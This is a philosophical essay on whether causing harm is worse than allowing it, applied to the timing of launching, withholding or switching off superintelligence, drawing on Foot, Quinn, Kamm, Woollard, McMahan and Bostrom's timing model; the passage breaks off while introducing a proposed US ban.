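# Doing and allowing harm in the timing of superintelligence: responsibility for waiting and for acting too soon

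## What is the question, and what do the terms mean?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. The disagreement bears on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, because people have to decide when to let such a system act. They may allow a great many deaths that it would have prevented if they hold it back, or cause a deadly catastrophe if they give it power too early.

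Both those who would slow AI and those who are building it face moral accusations. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder" (reported in Fortune, 2023). In the thread *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, a participant asked, "Who gave AI labs the right to risk the lives of 8 billion people?"

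Andreessen's charge combines a forecast that slowing AI will lead to deaths with a verdict that this is murder, and the forecast could be true even if the verdict is false. More people die when a health ministry pays for one hospital instead of two, but hardly anyone calls the minister a murderer. The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* mentions only regulation, but Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" also covers a company that holds back its own model.

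The person who asked the question on the EA Forum granted that people alive today might have reason to accept some risk of extinction, but objected to a few companies accepting it on everyone's behalf. A participant who favored faster AI, partly for the sake of people now alive, replied that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it was not very compelling. If that is right, we should judge the labs and the people who would stop them by the same calculation of harms and benefits.

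### The choice and what waiting costs

Empowering a superintelligence means giving it authority or freedom to act on a scale that could save or destroy very many people. Withholding it means refraining from building or releasing it, switching it off, or forbidding others to build or release it. A laboratory can build a superintelligence without empowering it by keeping it confined for study. All the ways of withholding leave the world without a superintelligence at work, but they involve different treatment of the people it would have helped. A company that never trains the system declines to help them, while a government that forbids the training prevents a rescue by stopping someone else from saving people in danger. It is not obvious that the two belong in the same moral category.

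In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from "disease, aging, and other tragedies" on the path that forgoes superintelligence. That is about 62 million a year and covers all causes of death. The death toll of delay is smaller, because it includes only the deaths that superintelligence would have averted. Bostrom assumes that success would lower mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. At that rate, a population of eight billion would still lose some 16,000 people a day. If the superintelligence turned out to be harmful, empowering it sooner would not have saved anyone.

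Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients across the world. A superintelligence might shorten this lag without eliminating it. In that case, the deaths that result from a month's delay are those in the extra month before the cures arrive. Most of the people who die during the delay itself would have died even without it.

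Ordinary medicine would have saved some of the others. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the argument relies on the 170,000 figure without estimating how likely biotechnology is to save the same people over the next few decades. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-aging therapy could delay the best launch date considerably, but does not estimate how likely one is. So at present death rates, at most 170,000 ordinary deaths a day can be attributed to waiting. That figure excludes deaths from rarer disasters, such as a major war or an engineered pandemic, which could happen during the wait and which a benign superintelligence might have prevented.

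### Doing and allowing

Someone does harm when they bring it about, and allows harm when they do not bring it about but fail to prevent it when they could have. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, gives the everyday example of someone rushing to an important meeting, who may not knock people over on the way but need not stop to catch a person who is falling. The reason for hurrying is the same in both cases, and the bruise may be too. The person in a hurry could also have prevented the harm in both cases, so being able to prevent harm does not distinguish doing it from allowing it.

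"Author" is a metaphor, and the British philosopher Philippa Foot gave an influential account of the idea behind it. She treats a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asks how the agent is related to that sequence. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she described two ways of allowing a sequence to run: forbearing to prevent it, and enabling it by removing an obstacle. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she added that a person is "the agent" of a harm if they originate or sustain the sequence that leads to it. A vehicle on a slope above a cliff will illustrate all four relations. Woollard takes three of these cases from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, and the fourth, for sustaining, follows their pattern.

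| Relation | What the agent does | The vehicle on the slope | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Sets the harmful sequence going | Pushes a stationary vehicle, which rolls over the cliff | Doing |
| Sustaining | Keeps the sequence going when it would have stopped | Shoves a vehicle that is slowing to a halt | Doing |
| Enabling | Removes a barrier that would have stopped the sequence | Kicks away a rock in the path of a rolling vehicle | Allowing |
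| Forbearing to prevent | Leaves undone something that would have stopped the sequence | Does not put a rock in the path of a rolling vehicle | Allowing |

Foot's scheme surprisingly counts enabling harm as merely allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard 2024) notes that kicking away a rock that blocks a vehicle takes as much effort as giving the vehicle a push, yet on this scheme it only allows the harm, because the vehicle was already on its way. In 2008 Woollard judged the scheme promising but incomplete, since Foot gives no test for telling enabling from sustaining. In both, the harm would not have happened but for something the agent did. The lack of a test is a problem for the present question because someone who frees a superintelligence that then carries out a harmful plan of its own might be initiating the harm, which Foot counts as doing it, or removing a barrier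 to it, which Foot counts as allowing it.

Foot's question is always about one particular harm. Woollard illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a king stops his queen from choking and at the same moment stabs her in the thigh. The queen is far better off than if the king had stayed away, but he has still wounded her. Similarly, if a superintelligence cured most diseases and also killed a million people, the cures would not change who had brought about the killings.

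Disputes about harm are often about the baseline, the situation used for comparison when deciding whether people were harmed or merely not helped. Suppose a patient dies of a disease that superintelligence would have found a cure for. The patient has lost nothing compared with a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, but a ban has taken something away compared with a world in which a company was about to release it.

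### Three distinctions that look similar

The distinction between doing and allowing harm may not be the same as the distinction between acting and not acting. Foot gives the example of an actor who does harm by failing to turn up for a performance, which spoils the play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from Bennett in which a benefactor allows a starving child to die by phoning an attorney to cancel a direct debit. Philosophers dispute how to classify both cases, and Warren Quinn, who offered a rival to Foot's account, bases the whole distinction on action and inaction.

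Foot's side of that dispute is attractive when machines are involved, though. Foot observes that a respirator that somebody had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as one that runs until somebody turns it off. Similarly, a superintelligence might run under a license that lapses every month or one that lasts until an official revokes it, and it would be odd if that difference settled who was responsible for the deaths that followed. Signing a ban is also as much an action as signing a release. Experiments on omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, therefore bear on doing and allowing only where that distinction matches the one between acting and failing to act.

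Whether someone does or allows harm is a separate question from whether they intend it. A driver who hits a pedestrian without noticing has done harm, and someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune has allowed a death on purpose. Foot separated the two questions while examining the doctrine of double effect, the Catholic teaching that one may sometimes bring about as a side effect what one may not aim at. She came to think that the doctrine's appeal came from the difference between doing and allowing. In the argument over superintelligence, intentions are much alike on both sides, so they do not distinguish waiting from acting too soon. Supporters of a pause foresee that some patients may die for want of cures, and developers foresee some chance of catastrophe, but neither group wants anyone to die.

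Of the three, probability is the easiest to confuse with the difference between doing and allowing harm, because deaths from disease arrive every day while the catastrophe is only a chance. But how likely a harm was doesn't settle whether someone did it or allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a poisoner whose victim dies has killed, even if there was a 20% chance that the poison would fail. And a person can guarantee the death of a plant by not watering it, if nobody else is able to. Probability does change ex ante risk, which is a person's chance of suffering harm as judged before anyone knows how things turn out. It is a further question whether a rule against doing harm also forbids imposing a small risk of it. The contrast in certainty is also smaller than it looks. People will certainly die during a delay, but whether superintelligence would have saved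 them is uncertain for much the same reason that the catastrophe is, which is that nobody knows how it would behave.

### Permissibility and culpability

These definitions leave open whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people accept killing in self-defense, which is doing harm, but are appalled by parents who allow their child to die by failing to feed them. Andreessen skips the moral question by using the word "murder", which already means a wrongful killing.

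Philosophers who think the distinction matters usually claim that it affects permissibility, or whether someone may perform an act at all. In a strong form, the claim is that there is a constraint, a moral rule against doing harm even when doing it would prevent greater harm. Permissibility is different from culpability, which is the degree of blame an agent deserves, given what they knew, intended and could control.

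Foot illustrates the difference between aiming at a death and foreseeing it with merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers aimed at the deaths, but Foot counts both groups as murderers. She adds that a believer in double effect can consider both groups equally wicked, because the believer holds only that the difference between aiming and foreseeing sometimes affects what one may do.

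Quinn makes a parallel point about doing and allowing, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse than one by a neighbor. Quinn thinks blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. If so, withholding superintelligence could be much easier to justify than empowering it, yet someone who withheld it for a bad reason could deserve as much blame as someone who empowered it for a bad reason.

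The question of who is more to blame, those who wait while people die or those who act too soon, is separate from the question of whether either choice was permissible. A developer who tests a system honestly, wrongly concludes that it is safe and empowers it may have done something impermissible but deserve little blame. An official who blocks a safe system to please a donor may deserve a great deal of blame, even if caution was permissible at the time.

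The other question is whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm should affect timing at all. Bostrom leaves it out of his calculation, in which a year of life counts the same whether it is lost to a failed launch or to cancer. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would leave it out too. But suppose doing harm is worse than allowing it, withholding superintelligence is a way of allowing deaths, and empowering a system that turns harmful is a way of doing harm. Then deaths from a premature launch count for more than deaths from waiting, and the right date is later than a plain count of lives would suggest.

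## Why might doing harm be harder to justify than allowing it?

A moral preference for waiting over acting too soon can rest on the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard illustrates this claim in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. You may let Bob drown in a river if jumping in to save him would kill you, but you may not push him into the river to save your own life, even though the stakes are the same in both cases.

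Foot makes the same point with two rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from the tide and have no time to stop for one person in some other danger. In the second, the one person is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and you can reach the five only by driving over them. Either way the choice is between one death and five, yet Foot thinks you may drive on in the first case but not the second.

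Another of Foot's cases is closer to superintelligence. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who can't be moved. The death would be a side effect that helps nobody. Foot still thinks making the gas is quite different from letting one patient die because a scarce drug could save five others. A superintelligence that cured diseases but also killed people through a design flaw would resemble the gas, although the hospital knows about the fumes, while a developer would only fear that there might be a flaw.

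### The bathtub cases

*Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975) opposes this distinction with an example of two men who each stand to gain a large inheritance if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in planning to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

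Rachels thinks that Jones, who lets someone die, behaves no better than Smith, who kills. Since this is the only difference between them, he concludes that it has no moral importance in itself. He thinks killings usually seem worse because murderers tend to have worse motives than doctors who let patients die. If Rachels is right, a developer who launches a superintelligence and an official who holds it back are morally equivalent, provided that their motives are equally good and they expect the same number of deaths.

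The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two attempts to find a difference between Smith and Jones. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing the child and letting him die, while Smith had no chance to let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds the child already drowning and kills him anyway. This seems worse than what Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But the third man may seem worse only because he goes out of his way to kill.

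Frances Kamm asks us to imagine that killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith to do this, but not Jones. This test won't persuade anyone who doesn't share her reaction.

Shelly Kagan has a better reply, though he is a critic of the doctrine. Rachels assumes that if a feature of an act matters anywhere, it makes the same difference everywhere, as if each feature had a fixed score and we added up the scores. Kagan calls this the additive assumption and sees no reason to accept it, since one feature may change the importance of another. Rachels's method also leads to contradictory results, because Foot's two rescues differ only in whether the driver kills or lets die, and there the difference seems to matter a great deal.

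Foot explains why the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't seem to matter in the bathroom case. Charity and the special care we owe children require Jones to pull the child out, and nothing excuses him from doing so. The driver in the first rescue case has an excuse for not stopping, because five people would die if he did.

Woollard also quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines mixed with green persimmon juice. Someone who can't tell them apart has not shown that the wines are the same, because the juice could be masking a difference. The malice of Smith and Jones could hide a moral difference in the same way. Woollard is just as cautious about examples that support the distinction, which at most show that people treat it as important. Its defenders still have to explain why it is important, given that someone dies either way.

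### Rights and a say over one's own body

Foot argues that people have rights against interference and rights to goods or services, and that interfering with people usually takes more justification than withholding help. Interfering means breaking into an existing sequence of events and starting a new one, so it normally involves doing harm. The good of others can therefore override someone's right to be saved without overriding their right not to be killed. Patients who need a cure that only superintelligence could find have at most a right to help, while anyone a failed launch would kill has a right against interference.

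Foot holds that people may redirect a danger that already exists. We may divert a flood toward an area with fewer people, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people than the flood. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would be a new danger rather than a redirected form of an existing one, such as cancer or old age.

However, Foot says explicitly that she has not argued that it is always wrong to injure one person to aid others, whatever the balance of good and evil. She also treats cases involving a great many people as a separate matter. These reservations matter a great deal for the timing of superintelligence, where billions of lives are at stake both in waiting and in acting too soon.

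Woollard agrees that rights against interference are stronger, but objects that Foot doesn't explain why. Quinn (1989) offers a reason in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, and Woollard sets it out by considering each alternative in turn.

If rights to aid were stronger than rights against being harmed, we should kill two people when that is the only way to save one. But once we threaten the two, they also have rights to be saved, which together outweigh the right of the one. Quinn concludes that this ranking is incoherent, although Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have criticized this inference.

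If the two kinds of right were equally strong, whether others may destroy your body would depend only on whether they stand to gain more than you stand to lose. Your own wishes would make no difference. Quinn thinks your body would then belong to the human community, because it is yours only if your say over it can override the greater needs of others.

This argument has some force against a premature launch. The developers would be risking other people's bodies based on a calculation of what humanity could gain, which is the kind of reasoning Quinn rejects. Patients who die because nobody has built a superintelligence have not lost their say over what happens to them, since nobody has done anything to their bodies. But people can also consent to the risk, and a dying patient who wants the launch to go ahead, knowing the danger, has a much weaker complaint than a neighbor who opposed it.

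Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing and allowing harm, objects that Quinn has not shown what is special about rights against interference. Ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half would also give people a say in what happens to them. That ranking would be arbitrary, but she thinks its rationale would be no worse than Quinn's.

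### Imposing on others

Woollard tries to fill the gap with the idea of imposition. According to *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Blair's (2015) review of her book, she distinguishes two kinds. You impose on me causally when a chain of events leads from your behavior to an effect on something that belongs to me. You impose on me normatively when morality requires me to use what belongs to me to meet your needs.

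Owning something involves protection against others damaging it and against having to give it up whenever they need it more. A car isn't really mine if other people may take it apart whenever they need to, or if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive to work. Woollard argues that our bodies, too, belong to us only if others may not harm them and we are sometimes free not to use them for others' benefit, so we need both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. This is a fair answer to Howard-Snyder, since giving priority to the upper half of the body would leave the lower half open to everyone's use.

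The permission to allow harm has limits. According to Blair, Woollard thinks we must make substantial one-off sacrifices for strangers when we are personally involved in an emergency, and smaller regular contributions to people in continuing need. Woollard adds that someone may have to prevent a serious harm if doing so requires only a trivial sacrifice.

A laboratory that never builds a superintelligence can appeal to the permission to withhold one's own body or property, because building one would take over its staff, money and machines for years. A laboratory with a finished system it knew to be safe could not appeal to this permission so easily. If running the system cost almost nothing, leaving it switched off would be like refusing to throw a rope to someone drowning. An official who bans the system can't appeal to the permission at all, because nobody was asking to use the official's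 own body or property.

### What the victims already had

Woollard builds partly on Kamm, whose own defense compares what the victims lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks two features of letting someone die can make it easier to justify than killing. The victim loses only life that they would have had with the agent's help, and the alternative to letting them die is for someone to interfere with the agent. On this view, people have a stronger claim, relative to an agent, to what they have independently of that agent's current efforts.

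A failed launch might kill a healthy 30-year-old who would otherwise have had 50 more years of ordinary life without any help from the developers. An 80-year-old who dies a month before the cures arrive may lose far more, since life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 1,400 years on Bostrom's assumption. But nearly all of those years would have depended on the superintelligence. Someone who counts every year equally will think the 80-year-old loses much more. Kamm can accept this and still hold that the 30-year-old has the stronger claim against the people responsible.

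Supporters of an early launch might answer that aging will kill the 30-year-old too. Foot discusses cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. In one version he will drown with everyone else, and Foot thinks they may blast him out with dynamite because he will die whatever they do. But the fat man has very little time left, while the 30-year-old has decades, which are what Kamm's principle protects. The comparison works much better for people who are close to death.

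Kamm's principle also does less to justify delay by governments than by laboratories. If a government stops a company that is about to release a cure, the patients lose years they would have had through the company's help. They depended on the government only for non-interference, so their claim against it looks more like that of the 30-year-old.

### Holding one another responsible

Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm without saying exactly where to draw it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his argument, when we hold ourselves to moral requirements, we see it as our task to regulate our own conduct in light of reasons. Regulating conduct is something we do, not something we merely allow to happen, so we already give special importance to what we do.

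Scheffler then argues that the moral requirements themselves must include some such distinction. If morality required only that we use every opportunity to bring about the best outcome, we would have to regard ourselves and everyone else purely as instruments for producing outcomes. But we don't treat people that way when we hold them responsible. We blame them because they deserve it, and whether they deserve it doesn't depend on the results of blaming them.

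In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Woollard makes the related claim that any nonconsequentialist theory of right action needs the doctrine or some replacement for it, because even stating such a theory requires distinguishing between respecting a value and promoting it.

If Scheffler is right, developers cannot excuse a disaster by saying that they chose the option with the best expected result. But his argument does little to help us compare a launch with a delay, because an official who decides to wait and a president who signs a ban are also regulating their own conduct. Scheffler shows at most that we need some distinction between what people do and what they merely allow, and we would still have to work out whether a ban does harm or merely allows it.

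### Can anyone say what the distinction is?

Jonathan Bennett thought that the distinction between doing and allowing harm would look unimportant once we understood it clearly. To define it without relying on moral judgments, Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, looked for the weakest fact about someone's conduct that is enough to explain the harm. If a swimmer drowns while you are out jogging, the fact that you did not pull them out is enough, but if a slug dies because you poured salt on it, we need to know what you did.

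The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version, in which you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most of them would have led to it. Bennett thinks the number of alternatives doesn't matter morally, and it is hard to see why it would. He suggests it only seems to matter because preventing a harm is usually hard when few of your options would prevent it, and failing at something hard is less bad.

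Bennett's account would explain much of the contrast between launching and waiting. A laboratory could avoid a catastrophic launch by doing almost anything else, but hardly anything it could do would produce a cure for aging. If a safe system only needed to be turned on, however, saving the patients would be as easy as leaving them to die. Bennett would then see no difference between killing them and letting them die, other things being equal.

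Woollard thinks the number of alternatives may matter more than Bennett allows. Requiring you to move your body in one particular way restricts your freedom much more than forbidding one particular movement. Similarly, a duty to build a safe system would dictate most of a company's work, while a rule against launching a dangerous one leaves it free to do almost anything else.

The main objection to Bennett's definition is that it misclassifies some cases. In one of Quinn's cases, a bomb will kill Bill if dust settles and completes an electric circuit, and any movement by Henry will prevent this. In a second case, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves. Most of Henry's options save Bill in the first case and kill him in the second. On Bennett's definition, Henry therefore does harm by keeping still in the first case and merely allows it by moving in the second, which seems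 backward. Quinn adds that Henry may keep still in the first case if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in the second even to save five.

Bennett replies that people can sometimes kill by keeping still. Someone who finds themselves sitting on another person's chest and stays there until that person suffocates seems to have done harm. That's right, but it doesn't explain why Henry's two cases seem so clear.

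Howard-Snyder's counterexample is more troublesome for Bennett's definition. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have left Victor dead, so on Bennett's definition Sassan merely allows the death. Yet Sassan plainly kills him. Similarly, an AI laboratory that released a deadly system would have done harm, not merely allowed it, even if a competing laboratory was about to release the same system.

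Kagan makes the challenge general by testing one definition after another. On one definition, an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. But suppose a king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and starves after the king refuses him food. The king merely lets him die, yet the definition counts this as doing harm, because without the king the brother would have inherited the throne. On another definition, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent reacted differently. But a drowning swimmer would have lived if you had helped, so refusing to help also counts as doing harm and the distinction disappears. Kagan and Bennett both conclude that no definition both matches our ordinary judgments and picks out something morally important.

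Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, replies that these tests wrongly assume that an agent does harm only if the agent's behavior makes a difference to whether the harm occurs. Sassan kills Victor even though Victor would have died anyway. On Woollard's own definition, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of what she calls substantial facts connects the agent to the harm. An absence is not normally a substantial fact, but it can be one if it goes against what people take for granted, such as the absence of oxygen in a room.

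Blair finds her moral argument convincing but not this definition. In Blair's example, bombs that use up the oxygen in the air have become common during a long war. The lack of oxygen would no longer surprise anyone, so by this definition a person who set off such a bomb would seem merely to allow people to suffocate. The example suggests that Kagan's demand for a satisfactory definition has not been met. This gives little reason to doubt that pushing Bob into the river is worse than failing to jump in after him. It is a bigger problem when the distinction is applied to superintelligence, because a machine that makes its own plans is an unusual case, and the definitions conflict in unusual cases.

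Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* offers another defense, meant to work even on Bennett's definition. Woollard argues that because nobody can consider every harmful consequence of their behavior, we have a duty to respond to those that are easy to notice. This may justify the distinction in everyday life, where we overlook most of the harms we could prevent. It would not help people who hold back a superintelligence after a public argument about how many patients will die.

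### Which defenses apply to superintelligence

Quinn, Kamm and Woollard's arguments against doing harm all apply to a failed launch if it counts as killing its victims, even if the developers meant well. The victims would lose lives they already had, through a decision in which most of them had no say.

How well people can justify waiting depends on how they wait. The permission to allow harm exists so that other people's needs do not take over our lives, and it excuses a company that works on something else. It does little to excuse a company that withholds a safe system, and nothing to excuse a government that stops someone else from using one.

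A duty to prevent deaths would not by itself entitle governments to launch early, because the constraint against killing does not depend on a permission to let die. Foot observes that parents have the strictest possible duty to feed their starving children but still may not murder to get the food. Similarly, a government could owe its citizens every cure within its reach and still not be entitled to obtain those cures by killing other people. How long this constraint should delay a launch is harder to say, because none of these philosophers specifies how many lives not saved would weigh as much as one life taken.

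## Is withholding superintelligence a case of allowing deaths?

There are four ways to withhold superintelligence: never building the system, keeping a finished one unused, switching off one that is already saving lives, and forbidding others to build or use one. Hardly anyone disputes that by never building the system, a laboratory at most allows deaths. Switching a system off and forbidding others to use it are harder to classify because both are actions, yet patients die of diseases that those actions did not cause.

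### The net, the respirator and the cancelled donation

Philosophers study such actions through cases in which someone removes a barrier to a harm. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) describes a person who leaps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and hurries off to other work. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away, and the jumper hits the ground and dies. Most people would say the enemy killed the jumper.

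By contrast, suppose a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die unless they can use it. If the doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five, the doctor seems to let the first patient die, and medical ethicists often describe it that way. In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner (2018) calls the claim that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows a death and does not kill the "Standard View". Bronner defends the view against the usual criticisms but admits that several problems remain.

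In McMahan's other case, you have given your accountant full power of attorney, and you learn that because of a misunderstanding the accountant is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a remote, impoverished village. You phone and stop the payment. You have acted, and villagers will die who would otherwise have lived, but few people would say you killed them.

Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count all three actions as doing harm. Quinn looks at the agent's most direct contribution to the death, which in each case is an action. Bennett's reason is that almost anything else the enemy, the doctor or the donor might have done would have left the aid in place. But this puts the donor in the same class as the enemy. Quinn and Bennett can add that the donor was entitled to make that decision, but they would still need to explain why this way of doing harm is so easy to justify.

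Samuel Rickless follows Foot in taking the opposite view, that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm. The jumper was already falling and the villagers were already starving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rickless thinks malice is the only reason the enemy looks like a killer. If a passerby moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless would say that the passerby merely allowed the jumper to die.

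This is only partly convincing. Someone who took the net away to use in the garden would still seem to have killed the jumper, despite bearing them no ill will.

Rickless also has to explain executions, since releasing the trap door under an innocent man with a noose around his neck removes a barrier too. Rickless replies that nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a new harmful sequence. The reply also matters for shootings because, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, the trigger in many guns works by, in effect, removing a barrier. Without the reply, the theory could implausibly count shooting a person as failing to save them.

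Other philosophers place these cases in a category separate from both doing and allowing harm. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. Hanser thinks this is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but that it is worse when the agent does not own the resources the victim needs. Timothy Hall speaks of denials of resources and gives ownership even more weight. He thinks the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, which is not true of ordinary killing or ordinary failures to help.

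Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use the term "enabling" but, unlike Foot, place it between doing and allowing. Someone who enables a harm has done something relevant to it, but no complete causal process runs from the action to the harm. They think morality can require a person to sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. Barry has also found support for a middle category in surveys of ordinary people's judgments.

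### McMahan's three tests

McMahan thinks that some removals of a barrier are killings and others are not. In his view, withdrawing aid counts as allowing harm only if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and the aid either still needs that person's contribution or has not yet begun to work.

The donor passes because the money is the donor's own and has not yet gone out. The doctor passes as long as the respirator needs the hospital's continued efforts. The enemy fails because the enemy provided nothing. McMahan also allows people to act as a team, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the net that the first one set up.

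| Kind of withholding | Same party provided the aid? | Aid sustains itself? | Aid already operating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory never builds the system | No aid exists | No aid exists | No | Allowing, since there is nothing to withdraw |
| A developer keeps its finished system unused | Yes | Makes no difference | No | Allowing |
| A developer switches off its own working system | Yes | Depends on who keeps it running | Yes | Allowing if it needs the developer, doing if it does not |
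| A government forbids a company to use its finished system | No | Makes no difference | No | Doing |
| A government forbids anyone to build the system | No aid exists | No aid exists | No | Unclear, since the tests concern aid that exists |

A ban takes up two rows because forbidding people to use a machine that exists is quite different from forbidding them to invent one.

McMahan describes the article's aims as partly constructive and partly skeptical, and would not want anyone to rely too heavily on this table. On the article's last page, McMahan compares killing one person to save two with allowing the two to die, and finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on that single occasion matters more than the whole of the life that would be lost. The doubt is stronger when the difference is millions of lives. Quinn would answer that people's bodies belong to them regardless of how many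 lives would be saved or lost. But this answer protects the people an action would kill, and barrier cases are where we can't agree on who those people are.

### Never building the system

A laboratory that never starts building superintelligence has no existing protection to withdraw. Its most direct contribution to any death is something it did not do, so even Quinn would count this as allowing the death.

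A laboratory that drops out while its rivals carry on may also allow few deaths, because it delays cures only by however much its work would have sped them up, perhaps a few weeks. All the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented occur only if everyone stops developing it.

It is unlikely that everyone will stop voluntarily. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that caution by a whole society typically takes regulation from above, and therefore coercion. He seems right, at least while several companies and countries want the technology. So people who defend a legally binding pause have to defend it as a ban, and can't rely on the easy verdict about the laboratory that chose to do something else.

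### Keeping a finished system unused

A developer that withholds a finished system on its own machines also allows harm on McMahan's tests, because the aid has not begun to operate. But allowing harm can be very wrong. A company that knew its system was safe and kept it idle for a year to raise the price of access would be letting people die for money.

In practice, the developer would not know whether a superintelligence was safe to release. The developer would be like a firefighter who has a net in the truck but suspects that it will catch fire and spread the flames to the next building. A firefighter who takes a minute to check the net is not refusing to help.

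Testing a finished system may also teach researchers much more than they could learn beforehand. In Bostrom's model, safety work speeds up once researchers can study the system, run it under constraints and perhaps use its abilities to help. Safety improves quickly at first, then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts months or a few years, after which deaths during the wait tend to outweigh the extra safety.

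Bostrom gets this result while counting a death from waiting as at least as bad as a death from a failed launch. So a short pause for testing can be justified without the distinction between doing and allowing. The distinction is needed only to justify waiting longer than the count of life-years supports.

Bostrom's practical advice is also in tension with the moral permissions. He suggests moving quickly toward the capability and then being ready to slow down before using it, because a pause adds the most safety at that point. But once the machine is finished, a company loses its best excuse for not helping, and the danger becomes its only good reason for holding back. A developer that followed Bostrom's advice would therefore have to justify every further month of delay by what it was learning about the risk.

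### Switching off a system that is saving lives

How bad it is to switch off a working superintelligence depends a lot on how it saves people. Suppose it adjusts the drugs and ventilators of intensive care patients, minute by minute, in thousands of hospitals. Switching it off without a replacement would resemble unplugging all of those patients. Suppose instead that it does research and has designed a cancer drug that factories now make. The drug would keep working after the machine stopped. The losers would be people waiting for its next discovery, who are in a similar position to people waiting for a system that a developer has finished but not released. Most of the lives that Bostrom expects superintelligence to save depend on slowing aging, so much of the loss would probably be of this second kind, at least early on.

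Under McMahan's tests, whether shutting down the system harms the hospital patients or merely allows them to be harmed depends on who keeps it running. If the developer supplies the electricity, staff and repairs, then withdrawing them is allowing harm. If the system earns its own income and arranges its own maintenance, it looks more like the self-standing net, and the developer who shuts it down does harm. It is hard to believe that the moral status of a shutdown depends on who maintains the system.

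McMahan's account has a similar difficulty with the gallows. If the executioner owns the trap door, keeping it shut requires continued use of the executioner's property, so dropping the prisoner might count as merely letting him die. Ownership of the equipment can't determine whether an act is killing or letting die in either case.

Reliance seems more important. After ten years of good service from a superintelligence, hospitals might have stopped training people to do its job. If it were then shut down, some patients would die whom an ordinary hospital would have saved before it existed. Kamm points out that people who are allowed to die lose only the life they would have had with the agent's help. This does not cover these patients, because they would lose the ordinary care they had before anyone offered to help. A developer that encouraged hospitals to depend on its system owes them time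 to prepare, even if switching it off counts as allowing harm.

An outsider who switches the system off does harm on McMahan's tests, like the enemy who removes the net. There can be an exception if the outsider and the developer are acting as a team. If the developer had agreed in advance that a regulator could stop its system on certain signs of danger, an official who did so would be acting partly on the developer's behalf, as the second firefighter does for the first. Without that agreement, an official who broke in and cut the power could justify it only by the danger.

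### The surgeon, the scientist and the factory

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid others from developing superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

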